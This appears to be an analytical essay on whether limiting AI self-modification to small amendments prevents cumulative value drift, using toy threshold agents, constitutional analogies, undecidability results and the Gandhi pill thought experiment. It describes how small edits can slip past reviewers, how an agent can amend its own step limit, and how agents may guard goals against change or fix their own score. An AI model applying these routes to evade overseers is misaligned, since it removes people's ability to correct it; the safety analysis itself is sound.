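# Can restricting self-modification to small amendments prevent cumulative structural value change?

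## The proposal to allow only small changes

An artificial agent self-modifies when it changes the instructions, memory, code or internal parameters that shape its later behaviour. This can let it repair its own mistakes, but its aims may also end up different from the ones its builders gave it. One proposed safeguard is to limit the size of each change, but it is an open question whether this also limits the total change after many modifications.

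Suppose an AI agent approves payments for a company and works from a rule file, a page of plain text that it reads before every task. Under these rules, it must refuse any payment whose estimated fraud risk is above 5%, and it must not send customer records outside the company. The agent may edit the file only by moving a number by one percentage point or by adding an exception for a small class of cases, such as letting the company's auditor see the records. No single edit looks alarming, yet forty-five of them can raise the refusal level from 5% to 50%. The agent may not delete a rule, but enough exceptions could leave no cases in which the ban on sharing records applies. Does limiting each edit put any limit on how far the file can change in total?

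"Values" here means what a system's rules and choices protect or aim at. The payment agent's values include keeping the company's money from thieves and keeping customers' records private, whether or not the agent has feelings about either. The definition is deliberately minimal so that it can apply to a text file, a trained network or a national constitution. Its drawback is that somebody has to work out what a set of rules protects, and two people reading the same rules can disagree.

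### What an agent can change in itself

*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) defines self-evolving agents by which of their internal states they can modify on their own, rather than by their components. Most current agents are built around a large language model, a network whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. The harness is the ordinary code around the model that feeds it text and runs the tools it calls for. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, sort self-changes by depth. The shallowest changes are to what they call assets: memory, skills, tools and the text the model reads. Deeper changes are to the architecture, meaning the harness and the way several agents divide the work, and the deepest are to the weights. The deeper a change goes, the more decisions it can affect and the harder it is to trace or reverse.

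The payment agent's rule file is one of the shallower layers. *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) scores reversibility at 0.95 for an agent's written description of itself, 0.35 for its memory and 0.10 for its weights. These scores are illustrative guesses, not measurements, but their order agrees with that of Zhou and colleagues.

Deep modification is already possible. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), language models edit a model's weights directly by writing Python code. The editor has a budget, but it limits only how often the editor can run the model to see what it does. The editor can keep changing weights after the budget runs out.

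### Why a step limit appeals

The obvious alternatives are to freeze the agent's rules or to let it rewrite them freely, and both are bad. An agent with frozen rules can't correct mistakes in them, so if 5% was the wrong level, or fraudsters change their methods, it will keep refusing the wrong payments. If it could rewrite them freely, it might drop the privacy rule in a single change.

Free rewriting also does damage when no harm is intended. *RIZZ* (2026) describes "context collapse", in which repeated rewriting of an agent's instructions gradually removes useful detail. To prevent this, *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) keeps the instructions as separate bullet points, each with an identifier and a count of how often it helped or harmed, and changes only the few that are relevant to a new lesson.

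Small changes are also easier to supervise. A reviewer can read a one-line change and, if payments start going wrong the next day, suspect that change and restore the old line. Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, support letting agents write rules in text while the weights stay fixed, partly because people can inspect and reverse every change.

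*SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest working example of a step limit. The system improves a "skill", a document of instructions that an agent reads before a certain kind of task. A second model studies the agent's successes and failures and proposes additions, deletions and replacements. The system ranks the proposals and applies only the best few, at most four per step at the start and two by the end. It keeps the new document only if the agent's score rises on held-out examples. Yang and colleagues cap the edits because an unbounded rewrite can erase useful rules, add conflicting instructions, or change too much in response to one failure.

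The agent scored higher with the cap than without it on tests of question answering (87.1 against 84.6), spreadsheet work (77.5 against 75.7) and mathematics (61.3 against 57.3). These gains are uncertain, because a cap of sixteen edits did about as well as a cap of four, and the mathematics score with a cap of four was 61.3 in one comparison and 56.5 in another. That 4.8-point difference is larger than the 4-point gain from having a cap.

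The bigger limitation is that the series of edits was short. The finished documents came from one to four accepted edits, and the tests measured success at the task. The experiment therefore gives some support to small steps as a way of learning a job, but almost no evidence about how four hundred edits would change a document and what it protects.

### The terms

An *amendment* is one permitted change that an agent or a polity makes to its own rules or values, such as a village library committee's vote to open on Mondays. A *threshold tweak* is an amendment that changes a number in a rule, such as extending loans from fourteen days to fifteen. A *narrow exception* keeps a rule but exempts a small class of cases from it, as when the committee keeps its ban on food in the reading room but allows babies' bottles.

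A *step limit* is a rule that each amendment may make only a small change to the version just before it. The library has a step limit if the committee may change the loan period by no more than a day per meeting. An *anchor* is a fixed earlier version with which every later version is compared. If the committee must compare each proposal with the rulebook from the library's opening day, that rulebook is an anchor.

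*Composition* means applying one amendment after another and treating the series as a single change. If thirty meetings each add a day to a two-week loan, the composed change extends the loan to more than six weeks. Tallam calls the corresponding danger in AI agents "compositional drift", where individually reasonable updates add up to a course that nobody authorised. The *reachable set* is every version that some series of permitted amendments can produce from the starting version. With only the one-day limit in force, the library's reachable set includes a loan of a year. If the village council also imposes a 28-day ceiling that the committee cannot lift, the reachable set includes no loan longer than 28 days.

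An *invariant* is a property that every permitted amendment preserves, so any series of them preserves it too, whether the amendments are small or large. If borrowing starts out free and no permitted amendment can introduce a charge for it, borrowing will still be free after a thousand amendments.

A *structural change* alters what the rules as a whole protect or aim at, or who can change them. A public library changes structurally if it starts lending only to the committee's relatives, even if details such as its shelves and opening hours stay the same. It also changes structurally if the committee hands its power to change the rules to its chairman.

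The *amendment rule* sets out which amendments are allowed and how people or agents adopt them, for instance by a two-thirds vote at an announced meeting. It needs watching because it is usually in the same rulebook as the other rules. The library's one-day step limit is part of its amendment rule. If the committee can amend that rule too, it can raise the limit from one day per meeting to two, and then to four.

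Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) make the same point about AI in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*. They define an agent's permissible self-modifications as the edits that its own control layer or an external lock allows it to commit. They argue that a check on those edits is worth having only if the agent cannot loosen or delete it.

### Three meanings of "small"

A limit on the size of changes requires a way to measure size, and "small" can mean at least three things: that few words or parameters change, that behaviour changes little, or that what the rules protect changes little. People switch between these meanings without noticing, even though an edit can be small by one measure and large by another.

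Counting changes is the easiest to automate. In *DUET* (2026), a problem-solving agent and an agent that grades it take turns improving. Its cap on edits is modelled on the one in *SkillOpt* and also falls from four to two. For changes to an agent's prompt, any unbroken block of altered text counts as one edit, so adding a word and adding a page each count as one edit. If a revision exceeds the cap, the system allows another try and then accepts anything up to twice the cap. Each agent's first update has no limit. The cap therefore only loosely limits how much a document can change, though this is not a fault in a method for raising test scores.

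*Sports Agent* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about data and pairs its edit budget with a list of edit types. Edits to the system's general instructions may "add, rewrite, or narrow a rule", so a single edit can replace a rule's entire content. The payment agent's limit is much tighter because it restricts the kind of edit as well as the number.

Even an honest count of changes is a poor guide to their effect on behaviour. Deleting the word "never" from the payment agent's privacy rule is a one-word edit, but it could reverse the rule. Small changes to trained networks can also have large effects. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) reports that setting one of Mistral-7B's roughly seven billion weights to zero reduced its score on a school science test from 80.3% to 25.6%, about what guessing would earn.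 Zeroing the two weights of largest magnitude in five other models had almost no effect, so neither the number of weights changed nor their magnitude predicted the damage.

Tiny edits can improve a model as well as damage it. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained just thirteen numbers, 26 bytes in all, on top of a model with 7.6 billion parameters. The model's average score on six mathematics tests rose from 40.3% to 50.1%, compared with 55.2% when every parameter was trained. However, fixed matrices spread the thirteen numbers across whole layers of the network, so training them changed a vast number of weights. The same edit would therefore be tiny under a step limit that counted trained numbers, but very large under one that counted changed weights.

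Limiting a change to a narrow subject also doesn't guarantee that its effects will be narrow. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw. The retrained model then gave harmful or hostile answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original. The effect did not appear when the training examples included a user asking for insecure code, for example for teaching. Because the code was the same in both cases, the researchers suspect that the model picked up something about the intent behind it.

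Exceptions written in plain text are easier to read than changes made by retraining, but they still have side effects. Tayebati and colleagues had agents write rules to fix their own failures, then replayed old tasks with each new rule in force. The replays led to 383 rejections. In 211 of them, the rule fixed the failure it was written for but damaged something that had worked before. The share of all proposed rules with this problem must be lower, since the 383 include only those that failed the replay. But a reviewer who checked only whether each rule fixed its target failure would have approved all 211.

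The last gap, between behaviour and what the rules protect, is the hardest to see from outside. Suppose the payment agent adds an exception under which edits made at night need no review. The next day's payments all come out the same, but the company has lost part of its power to correct the agent, so the change is structural. Conversely, during a wave of fraud the agent might refuse ten times as many payments as usual, a large change in behaviour, while protecting exactly what it protected before. A limit on behavioural change would allow the night-time exception and block the response to fraud.

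Wang and colleagues tried to show the hidden kind of loss in a toy experiment. They trained two learners on the same artificial task, stopping one after a fixed total amount of movement and letting the other move more than twice as far. Their accuracy was nearly identical, at 0.917 and 0.915. Both then got the same corrective training, and the learner that had moved further gained 11.8% less from it. That difference was several times smaller than the variation between runs, so the experiment illustrates the idea but is weak evidence for it.

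Only the third meaning matters to someone worried about an agent's values, and no one can measure it with a simple count. Practical step limits mostly use the first meaning.

### Why constitutions are evidence

AI agents that rewrite their own memory and self-description are in use, but their track records are short. Constitutions are much older rule systems that contain the procedure for their own amendment. The United States Constitution has been amended twenty-seven times since 1789, and each amendment has a public text, a date and a record of the debate. Tallam points out that when an agent loads a description of itself before every interaction and can edit it, the description works more like a constitution than a self-portrait.

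Constitutions also raise the question of whether a limit on amendment can itself be amended. Article V of the US Constitution lets Congress propose amendments by a two-thirds vote of both houses, and three-quarters of the states must then ratify them. It also bars any amendment that takes away a state's equal vote in the Senate without that state's consent. The text doesn't expressly forbid passing one amendment to remove this protection and then another to take away the equal vote. Lawyers disagree about whether that would be valid.

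Constitutions differ from a single agent in two ways that limit the comparison. First, constitutional change involves many actors, such as parties, legislatures and voters, who want different things and can block one another, whereas the payment agent may propose, judge and adopt an edit alone within seconds. Second, courts outside the amending body can often rule that a constitutional change went too far. An agent has no such outside check unless somebody builds one.

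Both differences seem to make drift easier for the agent. If a constitution changed greatly through small lawful amendments despite rival parties and judges, there is little reason to expect that limiting the size of each change would alone work better for an agent that has neither. A constitution that stayed stable is harder to learn from, because the rival parties and judges may have kept it stable rather than any limit on the size of amendments.

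## A toy agent with one threshold and a list of exceptions

Whether small amendments can add up to a large change is partly a matter of arithmetic, which is easier to follow for an agent with a single rule than for one with a constitution. Before each action, this agent estimates the chance that the action will cause serious harm, and it refuses if the estimate is above 1%. It may amend the rule by raising or lowering the threshold by up to a tenth of its current value, or by adding an exception for up to 0.5% of the cases the rule originally covered.

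### Emptying the rule

The first full-size tweak raises the threshold from 1% to 1.1%, and the second raises it to 1.21%. After n such tweaks the threshold is 1.1ⁿ percent, which is 10.8% after twenty-five. It first passes 50% at the forty-second tweak, when it reaches 54.8%, and the agent will then go ahead with actions that are more likely than not to cause serious harm. After forty-nine tweaks, all within the step limit, the threshold is above 100% and the agent no longer refuses any action under the rule.

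Each step is a share of the current value, so the steps grow from a tenth of a percentage point at the first to about five points at the forty-second. The agent would still reach 50% if every step stayed at a tenth of a point, but it would take 490 tweaks instead of 42.

Exceptions can also leave the agent with nothing to refuse, even if the threshold never changes. Two hundred non-overlapping exceptions, each covering 0.5% of cases, would exempt everything, though the file would still contain the rule to refuse anything above 1%. Overlap would slow this down a lot. If the exceptions fell at random, two hundred of them would leave about 37% of cases subject to the rule, and it would take 919 to bring that below 1%. In practice they would probably overlap less than that, because an agent writes an exception when the rule has just blocked something, and the rule doesn't block cases that are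 already exempt.

### Two harmless edits

Counting exceptions assumes that their effects add up, which isn't always true. Suppose the agent's file also defines an "emergency" as an immediate danger to someone's life, and uses the word only to decide when to wake the duty manager. One proposed edit exempts emergencies from the 1% rule, which frees 0.5% of cases. Another widens "emergency" to include any situation where delay would cost money, which describes, say, 40% of cases. On its own, the wider definition frees no cases and only makes the agent wake the duty manager more often. With both edits, the agent stops checking 40% of its cases, eighty times what one exception may free.

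Whether a step limit would catch this depends on how it measures the size of an edit. If a reviewer compares refusals before and after each edit, whichever edit comes later produces a drop of about 40 points and fails. A limit on the number of words changed would let both through. Both would pass, too, if two reviewers each tested one edit against the current file and then merged the results. The agent could also widen the definition gradually, starting with danger to life and adding health, then property, then deadlines, in stages that each free less than 0.5% of cases.

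Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves the general point for systems that combine capabilities. If two capabilities together produce a forbidden one, and neither does so alone, then a system with only one of them is safe and a system with both is not. This failure can occur only when some capability requires others jointly. If every capability follows from a single other one, checking the parts separately is enough. Spera found joint requirements in 42.6% of a sample of 900 recorded tasks in which AI systems used several tools. These were ordinary tasks, so the figure doesn't show that dangerous joint requirements are common.

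### How far many small steps can go

If each step can change the agent's rules by at most a distance e, then after n steps the rules are at most n × e from where they began, because the direct distance between two points is never longer than a route between them. A step limit guarantees nothing more than this, and since n can keep growing, it guarantees very little over a long series.

The agent gets that far only if its tweaks all go in the same direction. If each tweak is equally likely to go up or down, most of the movement cancels, and the typical distance after n tweaks is about e × √n. (The squared distance averages n × e², because the products of different tweaks average to zero.) With tweaks of a tenth of a point, 490 move the threshold by 49 points if they all go the same way, but typically by only about 2.2 if their directions are random. Moving 49 points at random would typically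 take about 240,000 tweaks, ignoring the fact that the threshold can't go below zero.

So it matters a great deal whether something pushes the series of amendments in one direction, and for this agent something probably pushes it toward a looser threshold. When the agent refuses a task, people notice at once and somebody complains. When it takes an action with a 2% chance of serious harm, usually nothing goes wrong. An agent that loosens its threshold and then takes ten such actions has about a four-in-five chance of seeing no serious harm. If it sees none, it will have ten completed tasks as evidence that the loosening was right.

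If the space of possible rules is connected, which roughly means it doesn't fall into separate pieces, the agent can reach every version of the rules by small steps. Suppose each step must be shorter than e. Any version closer than e to a reachable version is also reachable, so reachable and unreachable versions are always at least e apart. But a connected space can't split into two parts with a gap between them, so there are no unreachable versions. Beer (1981), in *Which connected metric spaces are compact?*, calls a space "chainable" if chains of arbitrarily small steps join any two of its points. With a smaller limit on step size, the agent needs more steps but can still reach the same versions. If a threshold can be anything from 0% to 100%, a thousand steps of a tenth of a percentage point are enough to get from any value to any other.

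A rule file is made of separate characters, so the space of possible rule files isn't literally connected. The argument still holds as long as the gap between neighbouring versions is never larger than the permitted step.

### Directions that no single amendment allows

Restricting the direction of each amendment as well as its size can also fail, because permitted amendments can combine to produce a change in a forbidden direction. A car can't slide sideways, for example, but a driver can shift it sideways into a parking space by steering while driving forward and backward.

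Northwestern University's *Controllability of Wheeled Mobile Robots (Part 3 of 4)* shows this for a robot that can roll forwards and backwards and turn on the spot. If the robot rolls forward 10 centimetres, turns left by a tenth of a radian (about six degrees), rolls back 10 centimetres and turns right by the same angle, it ends up facing its original direction but about one centimetre to the right and half a millimetre forward. In general, four moves of size ε give a sideways shift of about ε². A hundred repeats move the robot about a metre sideways. If each move were a tenth as large, the robot would need ten thousand repeats to cover the same metre, because each cycle would shift it only a hundredth as far, but it would still get there. Northwestern University's *Controllability of Wheeled Mobile Robots (Part 4 of 4)* shows that a car with a reverse gear can reach every nearby position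 this way.

The manoeuvre works because rolling and then turning leaves the robot in a different place from turning and then rolling. The order of amendments can matter in the same way. Suppose the toy agent also has a list of standing approvals, which are actions it may repeat without a new estimate, and it can add an action only if the current threshold permits that action. While the threshold is at 1%, no single amendment can put an action with a 5% risk on the list. But the agent can raise the threshold seventeen times, to 5.05%, add the action, and lower the threshold back to 1% in sixteen steps. A reviewer who compared only the thresholds would find no change, although the agent now has permanent permission to do something five times as risky as its rule allows.

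### When the limit is one of the numbers

The agent has not changed the step limit so far, but it may be able to amend that too, like the library committee with its one-day rule.

Talmon and Elem (2026) formally define this situation in *Cardano's Voltaire Governance*. They study Cardano, a blockchain whose currency holders vote, mostly through representatives, on changes to its rules. They call a system self-amending if some permitted change alters the conditions for later decisions, such as raising the majority that future votes will need. All of Cardano's approval thresholds can be amended this way, as can the amendment rules of some states.

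The toy agent may raise the limit on amendments by a tenth of its value, from 10% to 11%. The new limit then permits a rise of 11%, to 12.2%. Each increase allows a larger one next, so the limit reaches 18% after five amendments, 61% after ten and about 3,980% after fourteen. The fifteenth amendment raises the threshold from 1% to 41%, and the sixteenth can take it past 100%. Getting the threshold past 50% takes sixteen amendments, instead of the forty-two needed if the limit stays at 10%, and each one is within the limit in force when the agent makes it.

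The limit could be locked so that the agent can't change it, or the agent could be allowed to change it only in ways that preserve some guarantee. But that requirement would need protection too. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, call the need for one of these two safeguards "gate integrity" and admit that they haven't solved the regress. Amendments to the limit can also do a kind of damage that ordinary amendments don't. *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?* (2026) argues that changing the mechanism that revises rules can impair the system's ability to detect or correct later changes.

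### What does bound the series

A safeguard against cumulative change has to bound the whole set of versions the agent can reach, and bounding each version separately may not do that. Wang and colleagues prove this for a learner that can change the family of predictors it chooses from. The learner keeps its general guarantee of learning from limited data if and only if there is a cap on the capacity (roughly, the ability to fit arbitrary data) of all the reachable families taken together. Capping each family separately isn't enough, because a learner that can move through infinitely many families may be able to fit anything, even if each family contains only one predictor and can fit almost nothing by itself.

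There are at least five ways to limit the toy agent's series of amendments. Each works only if the agent can't amend the limit, and each prevents some useful changes.

A fixed anchor would require every version's threshold to stay within one percentage point of the original 1%. The agent could make seven full tweaks, reaching 1.95%, and then raise the threshold by at most another 0.05 percentage points, however many amendments followed. Regularly replacing the anchor with a recent version, as some methods of training AI models do with their reference model, would remove this protection. An anchor also restricts only what it is used to compare, so an anchor on the threshold would miss the standing approval for a 5% risk. A fixed anchor also limits how far the agent can follow good evidence. If its risk estimates turn out to be five times too high, the right threshold may be 5%, and someone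 outside would have to move the anchor before the agent could adopt it.

If the first tweak adds at most a tenth of a percentage point and each later one adds at most nine-tenths of the one before, the total (0.1 + 0.09 + 0.081 and so on) never exceeds one point, and the threshold stays below 2% forever. Requiring only that the steps shrink isn't enough. If their size falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the step number, so that the hundredth step is a tenth of the first and the ten-thousandth is a hundredth of it, the threshold still passes 50% after about 60,000 steps. A finite total also limits how far the agent can respond to late discoveries. After twenty-two steps of the maximum allowed size, it can raise the threshold by only about another tenth of a point, even if it then learns something important.

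A drift budget is a more flexible form of the same idea, allowing steps of any size as long as their total stays under a cap. Some systems that test each self-edit limit their total risk of error this way. Cardano applies a similar cap to withdrawals from its treasury. Talmon and Elem describe the 2025 limit of 350 million ada, Cardano's currency, and the software rejects any proposal that would take the total over the cap before voting starts. The cap seems to have limited withdrawals somewhat, since users had withdrawn 99.1% of it by March 2026. But the allowance renews every year, and the treasury held about 1.47 billion ada in July 2026, so five years of full withdrawals would empty it if nothing came in. Over a long enough period, an annual budget works like a step limit, with each year as one step. The holders' representatives can also vote to change the cap.

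Another way to get a finite total is to require every accepted amendment to reduce the true error rate by some minimum margin. Wang and colleagues show that the number of amendments then can't exceed the total possible improvement divided by that margin. If the toy agent's decisions are wrong 30% of the time, could at best be wrong 10% of the time, and must improve by at least two percentage points with each amendment, there can be at most ten amendments. Ten full tweaks take the threshold to 2.6%. The agent loses real improvements smaller than two points, and someone has to be able to measure the true error rate.

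Suppose the original rules forbid any action with an estimated risk above 5%, and no amendment may permit one. This limit is an invariant, meaning that every later version of the rules keeps it, whatever the size of the amendments. Tripunitara and Li give an example from computer security in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*. A user can grant permission to read a file only if some user already has that permission. Nobody has it at the start, so no sequence of commands can give it to anyone. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) proposes building AI systems in a similar way, from components proven to have a property, combined only by operations proven to preserve it.

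An invariant leaves everything outside it unprotected, so the toy agent can still free every case between 1% and 5%. Changes elsewhere in the agent can also weaken the invariant. If the agent may revise how it estimates risk, and each revision cuts the estimates by a tenth, then after twenty-two revisions an action with a true risk of 50% has an estimate of 4.9%. The invariant still formally holds, but it no longer covers that action. Extending it to cover the estimates would prevent this, but the agent then couldn't correct an estimator that was too cautious.

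The step limit bounds the threshold only if the permitted values have a gap wider than any permitted step. Suppose the threshold may take any value up to 2% for real work, or exactly 20% for simulations in which nobody can get hurt, but nothing in between. From 2%, the largest tweak would reach 2.2%, which isn't permitted, so the agent can never get to 20% by itself. This protection fails if the agent has any way around the gap. If it could amend the step limit, fourteen increases would make the limit large enough to cross the gap, and two hundred exceptions would make the threshold irrelevant. The agent also loses every setting inside the gap, including 5%, which might have been the best threshold for real work.

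The system could limit drift by pulling the threshold back toward its starting value of 1%, removing a tenth of the excess after each amendment. If each amendment adds a tenth of a percentage point, the threshold levels off just below 2%, where each pull removes about as much as the next amendment adds. If each amendment instead adds a tenth of the current value, the same pull lets the threshold climb to about 10% before it levels off. Any pull below about 9.1% of the excess fails to stop this proportional growth. With a 5% pull, the threshold passes 50% after seventy-three rounds, compared with forty-two with no pull. A pull strong enough to stop the growth counteracts good amendments as well as bad ones. If 1.5% is the right threshold, an agent restricted to steps of a tenth of a point has to use half its allowance every round just to stay there.

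### Checking a series in advance

An alternative to restricting amendments is to check them in advance. A program would take the current rules and the permitted amendments and report whether any series of those amendments leads to a bad outcome. A few lines of arithmetic can do this for the toy agent, but no program can do it for rule systems in general.

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, proved this for the permissions on a shared computer. The permissions are kept in a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each file. Each cell lists the rights that user or program has over that file, such as reading it or owning it. A command checks whether certain rights are in the table and, if they are, carries out a fixed list of operations. Each operation enters or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a user or file. Commands are simple,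 with no loops or branches. A right "leaks" if a command enters it into a cell that didn't have it. The question is whether any series of commands can leak a given right from a given starting table.

Their proof shows that such a table can imitate any computer program. It uses a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and rewrites a long tape one cell at a time. Each cell of the tape becomes a user in the table, ownership links each user to the next, and the symbols on the tape become rights. One command then simulates one step of the machine, and a particular right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state. No method can tell for every Turing machine whether it will reach that state, so no method can tell for every permission system whether a right will leak.

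Keeping each step small does not help here, because each command in the construction already affects only two neighbouring cells of the tape. The difficulty comes entirely from the length of the series of commands.

Choosing a different baseline doesn't help either. Tripunitara and Li noticed that the phrase "where it did not exist before", used of a right entering a cell, has two readings. "Before" could refer to the table just before the command, like a step limit, or to the table at the start, like an anchor. They showed that whether a right can enter a cell in this way is undecidable under both readings. An anchor still works as a restriction if someone enforces it at every step, but no one can predict in general whether an unrestricted series of changes will stay near it.

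If each command performs only one operation, however, an algorithm can always answer the question, though Harrison and colleagues admit that such systems are "not terribly realistic". (Their proof that the problem is in the complexity class NP contained a mistake, which Tripunitara and Li repaired.) If no command can create new users or files, the number of possible tables is finite and a program can in principle search them all, but the search probably takes exponential time. Two hundred exceptions that can each be on or off give about 10⁶⁰ versions of the toy agent's file. According to Purdue University's *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*, the question stays undecidable even if deletions are banned, so that rights can only accumulate. But Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system in the same year for which the time needed to answer it grows only in proportion to the system's size, according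 to O'Reilly's *Foundational Results*.

Recent work applies this to AI. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that, for programs that can modify themselves without restriction, no algorithm can always decide whether a safety property that holds now will still hold after even the next change. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove that no fully automatic gate can accept every genuine improvement and nothing else. Their proof constructs an update that checks whether the gate accepts it, then behaves badly if it does and well if it doesn't.

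These are worst-case results, so they support only limited conclusions. A gate that tests a limited number of proposals, each for a limited time, can measure a score reliably, but the score may leave something out. Moser and colleagues give an example that involves no trickery by the agent. There are twenty tasks and a test with a time limit. The first version of the agent solves all twenty tasks, but too slowly, so its measured score is zero. Each update passes the gate, making the agent fast at one task and unable to solve another. After ten updates, the measured score has risen from zero to ten, while the number of tasks the agent can solve has fallen from twenty to ten. An occasional test with a longer time limit would have shown the loss.

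### Catching the drift in time

That last remedy suggests the best defense of the step limit, which is that it only has to slow change enough for someone to notice and restore the old rules. It doesn't have to limit the total change.

A step limit sometimes adds protection that the anchor alone doesn't provide. Suppose the toy agent makes one tweak a week and a reviewer checks the agent after every four. The threshold can rise only from 1% to 1.46% between reviews. If the reviewer compares it with the original 1% and resets it each time, it never goes higher. Without a step limit, the agent could raise the threshold to 50% on the first day and work that way for a month before the review.

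The argument works only if there is a limit on how often the agent can amend its rules, as well as on how much. At one tweak a minute, the agent can make forty-two tweaks in forty-two minutes, and a monthly review comes far too late. The reviewer must also keep using the original as the baseline. Comparing each month's threshold with the previous month's limits only the size of each monthly step. If the reviewer accepts any rise of less than half the previous month's value, the agent can pass every review and still have a threshold above 50% in the eleventh month.

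The reviewer must also be able to detect the change, and small steps can make that harder. Suppose the reviewer tests the agent on 400 cases that the original rule covers, and the agent refuses each case only 90% of the time even before any exceptions are added. Two runs of the same version will typically differ by about two percentage points through chance alone, so the reviewer investigates only differences of more than about four points. One new exception lowers the refusal rate by 0.45 of a point. If the reviewer compares each version with the one just before it, almost no exception will stand out, and two hundred comparisons will produce about ten false alarms anyway. The rule can therefore disappear completely even though each step looks like noise.

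The same 400 cases work well when the reviewer compares the agent with its original version. After ten exceptions, the expected drop is 4.5 points and the reviewer has about an even chance of noticing. After twenty, the expected drop is nine points and the chance is about 97%. By then the agent has exempted a tenth of the cases, which is bad but far from all of them.

The reviewer could instead try to make each step visible by testing more cases. A 50% chance of detecting a single exception would require about 36,000 cases per run. Halving the size of the exception would quadruple that number, because chance variation shrinks only with the square root of the number of cases. A stricter step limit therefore requires more test cases per step and creates more steps to review. Someone relying on step-by-step review might do better with fewer, larger amendments, each big enough to show up in a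 test.

All of this assumes that the test covers what has changed. Tallam points out that overseers see only part of an agent's state, so the drift they measure can differ from the total. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) warns that rollback covers only the effects it was designed to recover, and recommends separate authorisation and physical or spending limits for actions with serious consequences. If the toy agent takes a hundred actions, each with a 5% risk of serious harm, before the reviewer steps in, we should expect about five serious harms that restoring the threshold to 1% won't repair.

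## Gandhi and the one-percent pills

The toy agent doesn't evaluate amendments against its own goals. An agent that did might refuse amendments that lead away from those goals, and could then stop a harmful series without any reviewer. But if each amendment also slightly changes the agent's goals, it will judge the next amendment by slightly different goals. The blogger Scott Alexander built a thought experiment around this problem in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012).

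Someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer. He refuses because he is a pacifist and doesn't want the deaths that would follow. Then someone offers him a million dollars to take a pill that lowers his reluctance to murder by 1%. A man with 99% of Gandhi's reluctance is still very unlikely to kill anybody, and the money could save lives, so he accepts. After each pill, he gets the same offer.

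Alexander supposes that the original Gandhi, thinking it over calmly, would go down to 95% for five million dollars and no further. But 95%-Gandhi decides about the sixth pill, and he cares a little less about pacifism than the original did. If every Gandhi is comfortable with a version of himself up to five points lower, 95%-Gandhi will go down to 90%, 90%-Gandhi to 85%, and so on until he is killing people in the streets of Delhi.

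As one commenter noticed, this treats each pill as removing one percentage point of Gandhi's original reluctance, so none is left after a hundred pills. If each pill instead removed 1% of what remained, his reluctance would fall to half after 69 pills and to a hundredth after 459, but never to zero. The percentage-point version is simpler and is enough for most of what follows.

### What the next Gandhi will accept

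A short-sighted Gandhi judges only the next pill. Each pill lowers his reluctance to murder by one point, well within the five he is comfortable losing, so he takes all hundred and ends with a hundred million dollars and no reluctance left. Planning ahead doesn't help him if he assumes his views won't change. He plans to take five pills and stop, but after the fifth his views have changed and he makes a new plan.

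Suppose the pills are the same size as before and each Gandhi tolerates the same amount of change, but Gandhi can now foresee what each of his successors would do. He works this out starting from the lowest percentages. A Gandhi at 5% or below would take all the remaining pills, because zero is within the five points of change he tolerates. 6%-Gandhi refuses, because one pill would turn him into 5%-Gandhi, who would continue to zero, a total drop of six points. Since 6%-Gandhi will stop, anyone from 7% to 11% can safely take pills until he reaches 6%. 12%-Gandhi refuses because one pill would lead him down to 6%, which is again a drop of six points. By the same reasoning, Gandhi would stop at every multiple of six, the highest of which is 96%. The original Gandhi therefore takes four pills, collects four million dollars and never takes another.

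A commenter on Alexander's post describes a voting game that stops in a similar way. A hundred people, ranked by how radical they are, vote repeatedly on whether to kill the most radical person left. Everyone wants those more radical than themselves dead, but wants even more to stay alive. The killing goes on until 64 people remain. The more radical 32 then vote against the next killing, because they foresee that it would lead to their own deaths. In general, the killing stops once the number of people left is a power of two.

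This protection is fragile because it depends on knowing where the series ends. If the pills stopped working at 4% instead of zero, the stopping places would be 10%, 16% and so on up to 100%, and the original Gandhi would refuse the first pill. If each pill removed 1% of what remained, there would be no last pill to reason back from. The protection is also vulnerable to mistakes. If 96%-Gandhi carelessly takes a pill, he becomes 95%-Gandhi, who will deliberately take five more.

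Another commenter suggests that Gandhi treat the whole slope as one choice, so that deciding to take one pill is deciding to take them all. This is correct if his successors are as short-sighted as Alexander makes them, and in that case he should refuse. But refusing means turning down a million dollars to avoid becoming 99%-Gandhi, who might behave exactly as he does now.

### Agents that guard their goals

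Gandhi's refusal of the murder pill illustrates a more general argument. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that almost all advanced AI systems will protect their utility functions, the rules by which they score outcomes, from modification. An agent that wants some outcome is more likely to get it if its future self wants it too, so it has a reason to keep its wants from changing. Omohundro allowed for exceptions, and some are easy to imagine. For instance, an agent facing a blackmailer might achieve more of its present goals if it made itself hate giving in.

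Everitt, Filan and colleagues formalized the argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016). At every step, their model agent acts in the world and also chooses the utility function or decision rule it will use at the next step. It can choose almost any, so the outcome depends on how it rates its options.

An agent that rates the future by whatever utility function it will have by then does best by adopting one that gives every outcome the maximum score. Everitt and colleagues call such an agent "hedonistic". They imagine a chess-playing agent that uses a bug in its text interface to fix its own score at the maximum, after which it has no reason to play well. A hedonistic Gandhi would take the murder pill if it also made him delighted with the results.

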